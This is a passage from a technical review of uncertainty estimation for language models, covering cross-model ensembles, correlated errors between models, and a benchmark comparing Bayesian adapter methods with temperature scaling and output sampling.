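The total score had the higher AUROC on all ten tasks, but each task had only 100 questions. Each model got between three and seven wrong on CoQA, and between three and nine wrong on translation. With five wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.12. HotpotQA is better evidence of a large gain because each model made about 30 to 40 errors on it. The translation figures are also uncertain because the paper gives averages of 0.315 and 0.384 in one place, while its results for individual models average 0.742 and 0.867. The table uses the second pair, which fits the gain described in the text.

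Declining to answer raised accuracy only slightly, from 64.1% to 64.9% averaged over the ten tasks. The benefit was larger for a system that answers only the questions it is most confident about. The error rate averaged over all levels of abstention fell from 0.315 to 0.268, and fell on every task. This fits another finding, that among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic scores than right ones.

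Sampling more answers from one model helped less than adding other models. On TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.74 with five answers from one model, 0.77 with twenty, and 0.89 with one answer from each of five models. The exact size of the difference is doubtful because two answers from each of five models scored 0.87 in this comparison but 0.82 in the main experiment. The gains were smaller when Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the other models with noisy copies of the tested one.

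They also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The method helped least on TruthfulQA, QASPER and GSM8K. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with many acceptable answers or phrasings, where models can differ without being wrong. The similarity function may be another cause, since two solutions that differ only in the final number can have similar embeddings. On TriviaQA, replacing embeddings with a model that checks whether one answer implies the other raised the average AUROC of the total score from 0.817 to 0.857.

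The epistemic score can also penalize a model for being more accurate than the others. Llama 3.1 was the most accurate of the five on GSM8K, at 69%. Its epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.346, so it was usually higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and adding it to the aleatoric score lowered AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. On TriviaQA, however, the total score beat the aleatoric score even when the tested model was a much larger Qwen model.

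Running five models also takes more time. On one graphics processor, the ensemble took 392 seconds, compared with 244 for the single model, mostly because the processor had to load four more models.

### Scoring an answer with a second model

A second model can also score an answer without writing its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run the first model's answer through a verifying model once and record the probability of each token. Their main score is the answer's perplexity under the verifier. For example, a two-token answer has a perplexity of 10 if the verifier gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, and 2 if it gives both 0.5.

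Across 15 pairs of models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own predictions. The next table covers only pairs in which the verifier was at least five points more accurate. Answer agreement means that the verifier writes its own answer and the system checks whether it matches the first model's.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA, with a passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
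|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Answer agreement | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Answer agreement did best on three of the four, but some of the GSM8K comparisons paired a model that was right 24% or 37% of the time with one that was right 90% of the time. A system that has already generated the better model's answer should use it. Perplexity is more practical for deciding which questions to send to the better model, because it needs one pass and no generation.

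The perplexity score fails when both models lack the same knowledge. When Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B's answers to TriviaQA questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the score had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.847 for the entropy of Mistral's own predictions.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on Helm. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%.

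When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. This rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a company adds only two percentage points on Helm, but seven on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where sharing an architecture adds eight.

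Models would sometimes pick the same wrong answer even without shared training, because question writers choose wrong options that look plausible. If three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of mistaken answers, two independent models that are both wrong will pick the same option 54% of the time. The cause of these matches matters for choosing models, but it does not change how much one should trust their agreement.

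In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) looked for errors shared by 37 models. All 37 missed 160 of the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If each model had been right only 30% of the time and errors were independent, the expected number would be about 0.02. On these 160 questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly from 23%, about what random choice would produce, to 100%.

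On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same answer, which was marked wrong. For six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Near-unanimous agreement on an answer marked wrong can therefore indicate a bad question, though Bradley says the key is right in most cases.

Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the variance formula used earlier for ensembles, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with an average of 92% for the individual judges.

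Correlations are also high outside multiple choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves, because two forecasters who correctly give every event a 60% chance have identical errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates on four data sets. Pooling the models reduced their bias by a factor of 1.00 to 1.65, while independent errors would have given a factor of 2.83 to 3.87.

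### What agreement is worth

Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, as on Helm, they agree on a wrong answer on 5.4% of questions. An answer on which they agree is then right with probability

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.054) = 0.90

Now suppose both are wrong on 20% of questions. Each model is still 70% accurate, so both must be right on 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 60%. The correlation between their errors is 0.52, close to what Hossain and colleagues measured for their three judges. The models agree on a wrong answer on 12% of questions, and an answer they agree on is right with probability

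0.60 / (0.60 + 0.12) = 0.83

The table follows the same two cases further, treating disagreement as a warning about the first model's answer.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the models agree | 54.4% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 90.1% | 83.3% |
| First model's errors that disagreement flags | 82% | 60% |
| First model's right answers that disagreement flags | 30% | 14% |
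| AUROC of the warning | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Correlation more than doubles undetected errors, from 5.4% to 12% of all questions, but AUROC hardly changes because there are also fewer false alarms. An AUROC from one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is to act on agreement. The same effect helps explain why Hamidieh and colleagues' epistemic score worked better on tasks where the models answered the same questions correctly than on tasks where each model succeeded on different ones (a correlation of +0.72).

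If wrong answers always match, as they must with only two options, accuracy when the models agree falls to 75% in the correlated case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed the same question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time, which would put that accuracy at about 78%.

### Choosing and weighting the models

Mixing models from different companies does little to ensure that their errors differ. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, pairs of leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. On numerical estimates, pairs from the same family did not have distinguishably more correlated errors than other pairs.

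Mixing strong and weak models lowered the correlation. It was 0.07 between the leading models and smaller open ones, and adding five open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best judges alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, where the task was hard for all the judges, the mixed group was the most accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for those three. Weak models' errors are different partly because weak models make many errors that strong models don't, so low correlation alone is a poor reason to include a model.

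Excluding related models is sensible when the relationship is known. Kim and colleagues' estimates for shared companies and architectures support this, and on Helm, when a text-and-image Llama model and a text-only one were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But the figure was 99.87% for two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A user would have to compare the two models' answers to discover that they count as almost one model.

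Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to do this without labeled questions. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well a file compressor could use one model's text to shorten another's. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, the distance is

( C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y)) ) / max( C(x), C(y) )

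where xy is the two texts joined together. Texts that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 bytes together have a distance of 0.42. Tieman and Markou then remove the part of the distance that remains predictable after they shuffle each text's bytes, which leaves differences in how the text is ordered.

Across ten benchmarks, pairs of models with a larger adjusted distance were less likely to give the same wrong answer. The rank correlation was −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning, and it was negative on every benchmark. Adjusted distance explains only about 5% of the remaining variation in rank, and without the shuffling step the relationship reversed. The study did not test whether an ensemble of distant models performs better, so the measure is more useful for spotting suspiciously similar pairs than for choosing which models to combine.

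The third reply is to weight models by accuracy. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this doesn't mean that the group had the knowledge. If every question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

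When errors are independent, the best voting weight for a model with accuracy p is ln( p / (1 − p) ). A 90% accurate model gets 2.20 and a 70% accurate one gets 0.85, so two of the weaker models can't outvote the stronger one but three can. If those three always make the same errors, however, they should get only the weight of one model between them and shouldn't outvote the stronger one. Good weights therefore depend on the correlations between errors as well as the accuracies, and estimating either takes labeled questions.

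Hossain and colleagues tested two rules for ranking majority decisions by reliability when judges may share errors. One gives less credit to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated, and the other counts only the supporting judges outside a group known to share a weakness. The second rule improved precision by 2.3 to 4.9 points when they introduced such a weakness artificially. On eight sets of real factual claims, neither rule had higher precision than a plain majority vote.

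## Results on multiple-choice and classification benchmarks

Most comparisons of adapter posteriors follow a protocol that Yang and colleagues set up in 2023 for Laplace-LoRA. Researchers train an adapter for a model of 7 or 8 billion weights on a small set of multiple-choice questions, then measure accuracy, ECE and NLL on held-out questions from the same set. To test performance on unfamiliar questions, they also train on OpenBookQA and test on ARC or on subjects from MMLU. Xiang and colleagues were still using this protocol in April 2026.

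The protocol doesn't measure whether a method's uncertainty is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) lists only calibration tests for BLoB, Laplace-LoRA, adapter ensembles and the single noise scale of Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB). It also lists ranking tests for some older methods that cover all of a network's weights, such as deep ensembles and SWAG.

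### Headroom

Samplawski and colleagues built *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* because they doubted that the usual datasets could distinguish good methods from simple ones. Their main complaint concerns headroom, which is how much fine-tuning improves on the pre-trained model. The table gives their figures for Qwen3 models with 8 billion weights.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | NLL before | NLL after |
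|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Winogrande small (fill in the blank) | 0.511 | 0.760 | 1.66 | 2.61 |
| Circuit Logic (output of a Boolean circuit) | 0.387 | 0.842 | 2.01 | 0.29 |
| SLAKE (yes-or-no questions on medical scans) | 0.789 | 0.892 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA (match a plot to its equation) | 0.673 | 0.966 | 1.92 | 0.09 |
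| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 0.502 | 0.513 | 1.75 | 4.76 |

Fine-tuning adds about seven correct answers out of 1,172 on ARC-Challenge, but the paper's appendix gives the fine-tuned accuracy as 0.912, which would mean no gain. When fine-tuning barely changes the answers, a Bayesian method can improve little except the confidence, and a single temperature may improve that as well.

The pre-trained model's score of 0.387 on Circuit Logic overstates the room for improvement. The questions have two possible answers, so 0.387 is worse than guessing. In another of the paper's experiments, several methods scored exactly 0.613 on these circuits with every random seed, which is what a model would score by always giving the more common answer. The pre-trained model was probably always giving the rarer one, since 0.387 and 0.613 add up to 1. Fine-tuning gained 46 points over the pre-trained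 model, but only 23 over always giving the more common answer.

Headroom is also a poor guide to where Bayesian methods help. SymbolicRegressionQA and Circuit Logic have a lot of headroom, but they also have 10,000 training questions each, and the ordinary adapter was already well calibrated on both, with ECEs of 0.016 and 0.027. On Circuit Logic it had a lower NLL (0.294) than BLoB (0.311), ScalaBL (0.356) and TFB (0.373). On MathVerse, which has almost no headroom and only 1,465 training questions, ScalaBL raised accuracy from 0.513 to 0.584, and BLoB and an ensemble of ten adapters both reached about 0.57. ScalaBL's gain amounts to about 22 of the 315 test questions, but accuracy also rose with the smaller vision models, so the gain is probably real.

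### Nine methods on Qwen3

The benchmark compares nine methods. An ordinary adapter, an adapter with weight decay, and temperature scaling each make a single prediction. An ensemble of ten adapters, Monte Carlo dropout in the adapter, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB each average ten samples. Every result is a mean over four random seeds. The text models have 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and the vision models have 2 to 8 billion.

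On OpenBookQA, the NLL fell with model size for every method in the table.

| Weights | Accuracy, one adapter | One adapter | Temperature scaling | Ten adapters | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.695 | 1.21 | 0.78 | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.819 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 billion | 0.912 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
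| 8 billion | 0.924 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 14 billion | 0.946 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Temperature scaling matched BLoB at every model size except the smallest, with one pass through the model instead of ten. The ensemble was far behind on small models but had the lowest NLL at 14 billion weights. The same happened on the medium Winogrande set, and Samplawski and colleagues also found the ensemble catching up on a 32-billion-weight model in their earlier ScalaBL paper.

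The ECE differences among the best methods are too small to interpret. At 8 billion weights, temperature scaling and BLoB both had an ECE of 0.033 on OpenBookQA, and ScalaBL had 0.026. The test set has only 500 questions, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.03 if it answered 350 of them with 99% confidence and spread the other 150 evenly over ten confidence bins, with an average accuracy of 75% on those 150. Each of those bins would have only 15 questions, so its accuracy would differ from the expected value by chance.

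Looking across datasets is more informative. The appendix covers eleven for the 8-billion-weight models. Ranking the nine methods on each, with 1 as the best, and averaging the ranks gives:

| Method | Average rank, ECE | Average rank, NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| BLoB | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| ScalaBL | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| TFB | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Ten adapters | 5.0 | 5.4 |
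| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| One adapter, weight decay | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| One adapter | 7.3 | 7.5 |

Four of the eleven datasets are Winogrande training sets of different sizes with a shared test set, so the order of the top three means little. But no Bayesian method beat temperature scaling overall on NLL, which temperature scaling minimizes. Monte Carlo dropout performed almost the same as a single adapter, which fits the earlier estimate that adapter dropout adds very little noise.

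Laplace-LoRA's results were inconsistent. It had the best NLL on the largest Winogrande set, but on ARC-Challenge its ECE rose steadily with model size, from 0.057 at 0.6 billion weights to 0.457 at 14 billion. At 14 billion its accuracy was 0.901, so its average confidence was about 0.44. This may be the same failure that appeared on Qwen2.5.

On SymbolicRegressionQA, the ensemble had a higher NLL than the single adapter (0.132 against 0.092). An ensemble's NLL can never exceed the average NLL of its members, because the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The ensemble's members must therefore have learned the task less well, on average, than the single adapter did, so the comparison partly reflects a difference in training.

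### Small training sets

Winogrande has nested training sets of different sizes, and Samplawski and colleagues used them to test how much training data it takes to eliminate the Bayesian methods' advantage. The table gives NLL for the 8-billion-parameter model. Assigning equal probability to the two options would result in an NLL of 0.69.

| Method | 160 questions | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
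| One adapter | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Ten adapters | 2.54 | 1.80 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| TFB | 2.06 | 1.87 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

With 10,234 questions the methods give similar results, and Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adaptation is most useful when data are scarce. But every run lasted 5,000 steps of four questions each, which is 125 passes over the smallest set and two over the largest. Some of the ordinary adapter's very poor NLL on the small sets must come from training for too long. The experiment doesn't include an ordinary adapter stopped after a few passes, which would be a fairer baseline.

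Temperature scaling needs labeled validation data. Winogrande had no validation split, so Samplawski and colleagues made one from 30,164 questions that appear only in its largest training set. Someone with that many labeled questions would normally train on more than 160 of them. But temperature scaling fits only one parameter, which takes far fewer labels, and it did just as well on the datasets with only 225 to 500 validation questions.

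A larger problem is that the validation questions may not resemble the test questions. On the largest Winogrande training set, temperature scaling made the 0.6-billion-weight model worse, raising its NLL from 0.70 to 0.75 and its ECE from 0.088 to 0.130. The temperature is a single number fitted to 30,164 questions, so chance can't explain this. The validation questions were probably easier than the test questions, so the fitted temperature made the model too confident. Temperature scaling therefore got its low average rank despite a poor validation set for four of the eleven datasets.

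The variational methods had a different problem on small models. On the small Winogrande set, BLoB with the 0.6-billion-weight model scored 50.1% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary adapter. It also had the lowest ECE of all nine methods, 0.016, because it gave both options a probability of about 50%, which matched its accuracy but was useless for choosing an answer.

### Unfamiliar questions and noisy images

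Researchers usually test models on unfamiliar questions by fine-tuning on OpenBookQA and evaluating on college-level MMLU subjects. Averaged over five subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model's NLL was 1.24 with an ordinary adapter, 0.77 with temperature scaling, 0.80 with ScalaBL, 0.81 with Laplace and 0.89 with BLoB. Temperature scaling worked well even though the temperature was fitted on OpenBookQA questions. Samplawski and colleagues consider this a poor test because the score depends mostly on what the base model learned in pretraining.

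Their alternative uses Circuit Logic, which can present the same problem as a drawn circuit or as a logical formula. They train on one form and test on the other. Going from formulas to circuits, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.645 with an ordinary adapter and 0.740 with BLoB, while always giving the most common answer scored 0.613. At 4 billion parameters, nearly every method scored only about 0.61. In the other direction, BLoB raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 0.660 to 0.803 but lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's from 0.784 to 0.664. Those scores varied a lot between seeds, so they don't establish that Bayesian adapters generalize better.

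Temperature scaling failed in one of these cases. For the 4-billion-weight model trained on formulas, it barely changed the NLL on formulas and raised the NLL on circuits from 0.77 to 0.85.

The methods differed more clearly on the medical scans in SLAKE. Samplawski and colleagues added increasing random noise to the test images, up to a standard deviation of 128 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and accuracy fell sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, the average entropy of wrong predictions was low for the ordinary adapters, meaning they were confident in their mistakes, and much higher for BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

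This measure covers only wrong answers, so a method that was unsure about every noisy image would score well. A doctor would also need to know whether the method was more confident when it was right.

### Choosing what to label

The strongest case for the Bayesian methods comes from active learning, in which a model picks the examples that people should label. The loop starts with ten random questions from SymbolicRegressionQA. In each round:

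1. Train a new adapter from scratch for 1,000 steps on the questions labeled so far.
2. Score 1,000 random unlabeled questions by uncertainty.
3. Add the labels of the ten highest-scoring questions and repeat.

Samplawski and colleagues score questions by mutual information for the Bayesian methods, following Houlsby and colleagues, and by entropy for the single-prediction methods. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace reached a lower NLL than the others for the same number of labels. ScalaBL did best, the ensemble and TFB were also strong, and BLoB did about as well as Monte Carlo dropout. This ranking is quite different from the one for calibration.

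The result combines two effects, the choice of questions and the reduction in overconfidence. In the first round, 1,000 steps of four questions would go over the ten labeled questions 400 times, so an ordinary adapter is likely to be badly overconfident whichever questions it is trained on. A Bayesian method could reach a lower NLL just by being less overconfident, even if its questions were no better. Training one fixed method on each method's chosen questions would separate the two effects, as would a comparison with random choice. The epinet experiments on BERT did include random choice, and most of the benefit there came from the selection, so the same explanation is plausible here.

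Temperature scaling suits this task least. Fitting it on SymbolicRegressionQA's 1,000 validation questions would take as many labels as the loop would collect in about a hundred rounds. Temperature scaling also does little to change which questions a model is most uncertain about.

Scoring takes most of the time in the loop. A method that averages ten samples needs 10,000 passes to choose ten questions, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary adapter.

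### Time, memory and adapter rank

Samplawski and colleagues measured inference speed and memory use on the Winogrande test set, with four questions at a time. Each sampling method runs the whole network ten times, so all were much slower than a single adapter and none was clearly faster than the others. They used no more memory than a single adapter because the samples run one after another. Running the samples together would save time but use more memory.

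Laplace-LoRA needs no repeated passes, but it was slower than a single adapter because it computes gradients for every question. Its memory use also grew much faster with model size than that of any other method. Most experiments ran on graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory, and a few that needed more ran on one with 80.

Adapter rank made little difference to these results. Samplawski and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with other ranks, including 4 and 16 instead of the usual 8, and BLoB and ScalaBL still did much better than the ordinary adapter and Monte Carlo dropout. They also tested the 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, whose ECE on the small Winogrande set was 0.311 with an ordinary adapter, 0.110 with BLoB and 0.085 with ScalaBL. That comparison did not include temperature scaling.

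### Whose settings?

Four of the benchmark's five authors also wrote the ScalaBL paper. The results don't obviously favor ScalaBL, which ranks third on NLL, behind a baseline that fits only one parameter. The authors' choice of BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL as the three most promising methods is harder to justify from their tables, where TFB ranks well below temperature scaling and behind Laplace on NLL.

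The hyperparameters are a more serious concern. Samplawski and colleagues copied them from each method's original code, where they had been tuned on other models. ScalaBL's were tuned on Qwen2.5, the predecessor of Qwen3, and Laplace-LoRA's on Llama 2. BLoB's failure on the smallest models may also be due to its hyperparameters.

TFB's tolerance was 0.3% on the training questions. Its inventors recommend a larger tolerance for overfitted adapters, so the small value probably explains TFB's NLL of 2.06 with 160 questions. The weight-decay baseline used 0.01, far below the strength that helped in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and it performed like no decay. A few hundred validation questions would have been enough to tune all of these settings, but only temperature scaling used them.

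### Other comparisons

Most other recent comparisons come from groups testing their own method. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) applied a Laplace approximation to LoRA-XS, a smaller kind of adapter, on Llama 2 7B. With rank 32, ECE fell from 0.153 to 0.043 on OpenBookQA, from 0.122 to 0.055 on ARC-easy and from 0.292 to 0.075 on ARC-Challenge. Laplace failed on the same ARC questions with Qwen3, so the failure depends on the model or the settings.

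Lin and colleagues also found Laplace well calibrated on Llama 2 7B. It had the lowest average ECE of the methods they plotted, 0.048 against 0.050 for their own Bayesian-LoRA, but its accuracy was 1.8 points lower. They agree with Samplawski and colleagues that post-training corrections, including temperature scaling, improve calibration but not accuracy.

Ensembles have also been tested on image classifiers. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library with its own benchmark, trained a vision transformer three times from scratch, including pre-training. Ensembling the three models raised accuracy from 80.67% to 82.19%. Temperature scaling then improved the ensemble's calibration further, so the two methods work together. However, these models were pre-trained separately, unlike an ensemble of adapters on one language model.

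Other groups have started to use Samplawski and colleagues' code. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), published in October, takes its nine baselines from the benchmark's reference implementations. This makes its baselines easier to compare with the benchmark's, but later papers that use the code without retuning also inherit its copied settings.

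## Weight sampling against output sampling on free-form text

The main lightweight alternative to a Bayesian method is temperature scaling on multiple-choice questions and semantic entropy over several sampled answers on free-form text. A Bayesian method is worth using on free-form text only if it flags wrong answers that output sampling misses, or flags the same ones with less computation.

### What each kind of sampling can detect

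Output sampling detects when a single model spreads its probability over several answers. If a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.5, ten sampled answers will almost always include a different one, and semantic entropy will be above zero. If it gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95, all ten will agree 60% of the time. A hundred samples would include about five other answers, but the same would happen with a right answer that had a probability of 0.95.

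Weight sampling can flag such a repeated error only if other plausible weight settings give different answers. The small bridge from the earlier examples opened in 1931, but a model dates it to 1937. Whether other weight settings give different dates depends on where the mistake came from.

| Origin of the wrong year | One model, ten answers | Ten adapters | Separately pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
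| The model is unsure of the year | Vary | Vary | Vary |
| This pre-training run confused two bridges | Agree | Mostly agree | Vary |
| The pre-training text gives the wrong year | Agree | Mostly agree | Agree |
| The fine-tuning data barely mention the bridge, and nothing else does | May agree | Vary | Vary |

If the pre-training text mentions the bridge only once, another run with a different seed might have learned the right year. Suppose three of five such models answer 1937 and two answer 1931, all with certainty. The mutual information is then 0.97 bits, although each model has a semantic entropy of zero. If most of the text about the bridge gives the wrong year, every setting of the weights that fits the text well will produce the same wrong answer, so weight sampling does not help.

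An adapter posterior is narrower still, because most of a model's factual knowledge is stored in the frozen pre-trained weights. If the fine-tuning set is 5,000 trivia questions that never mention the bridge, it gives almost no reason to prefer an adapter that answers 1931 over one that answers 1937. The posterior does cover uncertainty that the fine-tuning data leave unresolved. If a heritage office fine-tunes a model on its own records and the bridge appears in them once, some adapters may learn the date and others may not.

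Sampled adapters can still disagree about a fact absent from the fine-tuning data, because those data leave some directions of the adapter unconstrained. Suppose the base model's logit for 1937 is 3 higher than its logit for 1931, and sampling the adapter adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference. About one sample in 740 then prefers 1931. With a margin of 1, about one in six would. Because the noise is unrelated to whether 1937 is right, disagreement here mostly measures the margin, which the base model's token probabilities already show.

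### The cost in tokens

Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, each answer has 100, and we want ten answers. With output sampling, the model reads the prompt once, because all ten answers can share one cache of key and value vectors. With weight sampling, it has to read the prompt again for every setting of the weights. The last column of the table assumes that writing a token costs five times as much as reading one.

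| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total | Cost in units of one token read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers, one setting of the weights | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Ten answers, ten settings of the weights | 20,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 25,000 |
| 46 answers, one setting of the weights | 2,000 | 4,600 | 6,600 | 25,000 |

Weight sampling uses seven times as many tokens as output sampling but costs only 3.6 times as much, because the extra tokens are all input tokens, which cost less than output tokens. The same money would buy 46 answers from a single model, so a comparison at equal cost should give output sampling all 46.

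The gap grows with the length of the prompt. With a 50-token question and the same 100-token answers, weight sampling takes 5,500 units and output sampling takes 5,050, a difference of about 9%. The gap is much larger when the prompt contains a long document.

Varying only the upper layers would also reduce computation. If a 32-layer model keeps its first 20 layers fixed, the ten settings can share those layers' processing of the prompt, which cuts the prompt work from 20,000 tokens to the equivalent of 8,750. However, the more layers the settings share, the fewer ways their outputs can differ.

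Lin and colleagues' Bayesian-LoRA saves computation in a different way. The software can merge the posterior mean into the base weights, which adds no delay to ordinary use, and draw samples only when a user wants an uncertainty estimate. But a system that drew samples only when the merged model seemed unsure would miss the model's confident errors, and catching those is the main reason to sample weights.

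Output sampling now needs less compute too. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian formula and draws more answers for harder questions. This method needed 59% as many samples as the original to reach the same AUROC, which would mean about six answers instead of ten in the example above. It applies the Bayesian estimate only to the entropy and keeps the model's weights fixed, so it still misses errors that the model always repeats.

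### Five adapters against sixteen answers

A fair test would start from the same fine-tuned model for both kinds of sampling, use the same amount of computation for each and score the same answers. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* matches the number of answers by computing semantic entropy over five answers sampled from one model, and again over the most likely answer from each of five adapters. This puts both kinds of uncertainty on one scale, although the prompt has to be processed once for each adapter.

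The closest comparison with published scores is in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026). They trained five adapters on each dataset, with different ranks, learning rates and samples of the training data, and compared them with semantic entropy over 16 answers from the base model. They also tested Laplace-LoRA with 20 posterior samples. The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong answers with Gemma-2-9B.

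| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, entropy of the first token | 0.786 | 0.850 | 0.729 |
| Base model, semantic entropy of 16 answers | 0.709 | 0.811 | 0.723 |
| Laplace-LoRA, 20 samples | 0.812 | 0.845 | 0.792 |
| Five adapters, mutual information | 0.723 | 0.787 | 0.706 |
| Five adapters, entropy of the average | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.777 |
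| Five adapters, lowest probability | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.833 |

The last row is the paper's own method. It scores an answer by the lowest probability that any adapter gives to its meaning. If four adapters give an answer 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.4, its score is 0.4, although the average is 0.8.

Mutual information, which isolates disagreement, did about as well as semantic entropy. The scores that did better combine disagreement with overall confidence. The entropy of the base model's first token also beat semantic entropy on all three tasks, and it needs one pass and no sampling.

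The adapters' advantage is hard to attribute to weight sampling, because Manchingal and colleagues fine-tuned only the models behind the weight-based scores, and fine-tuning alone can improve both the answers and the confidence. Their comparison includes neither a single fine-tuned adapter nor semantic entropy over that adapter's answers. The ensemble was also scored on the adapters' answers, while the other methods were scored on the base model's. The accuracies they report suggest about 250 questions per task, so each AUROC probably has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04.

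Disagreement did better when Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passage with a wrong one, or replaced the question when there was no passage. Mutual information detected the change with an AUROC of 0.854 on CoQA, 0.723 on TriviaQA with a passage and 0.699 on TriviaQA without one. Semantic entropy scored 0.698, 0.675 and 0.556 on the same three tests. Malinin and Gales found the same pattern in translation, where disagreement was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than at ranking ordinary errors.

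They also turned the probabilities into a rule for abstaining. The system answers only if one meaning's lowest probability across adapters exceeds every other meaning's highest probability, with an allowance for answers it never generated. With Gemma on CoQA, it answered 47.6% of the questions when given the right passage and 3.6% when given the wrong one. The rule needs no tuned threshold, but the choice of ensemble still affects how often the system answers, since adding adapters can widen but never narrow the gap between a meaning's lowest and highest probabilities.

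### Noise added during sampling

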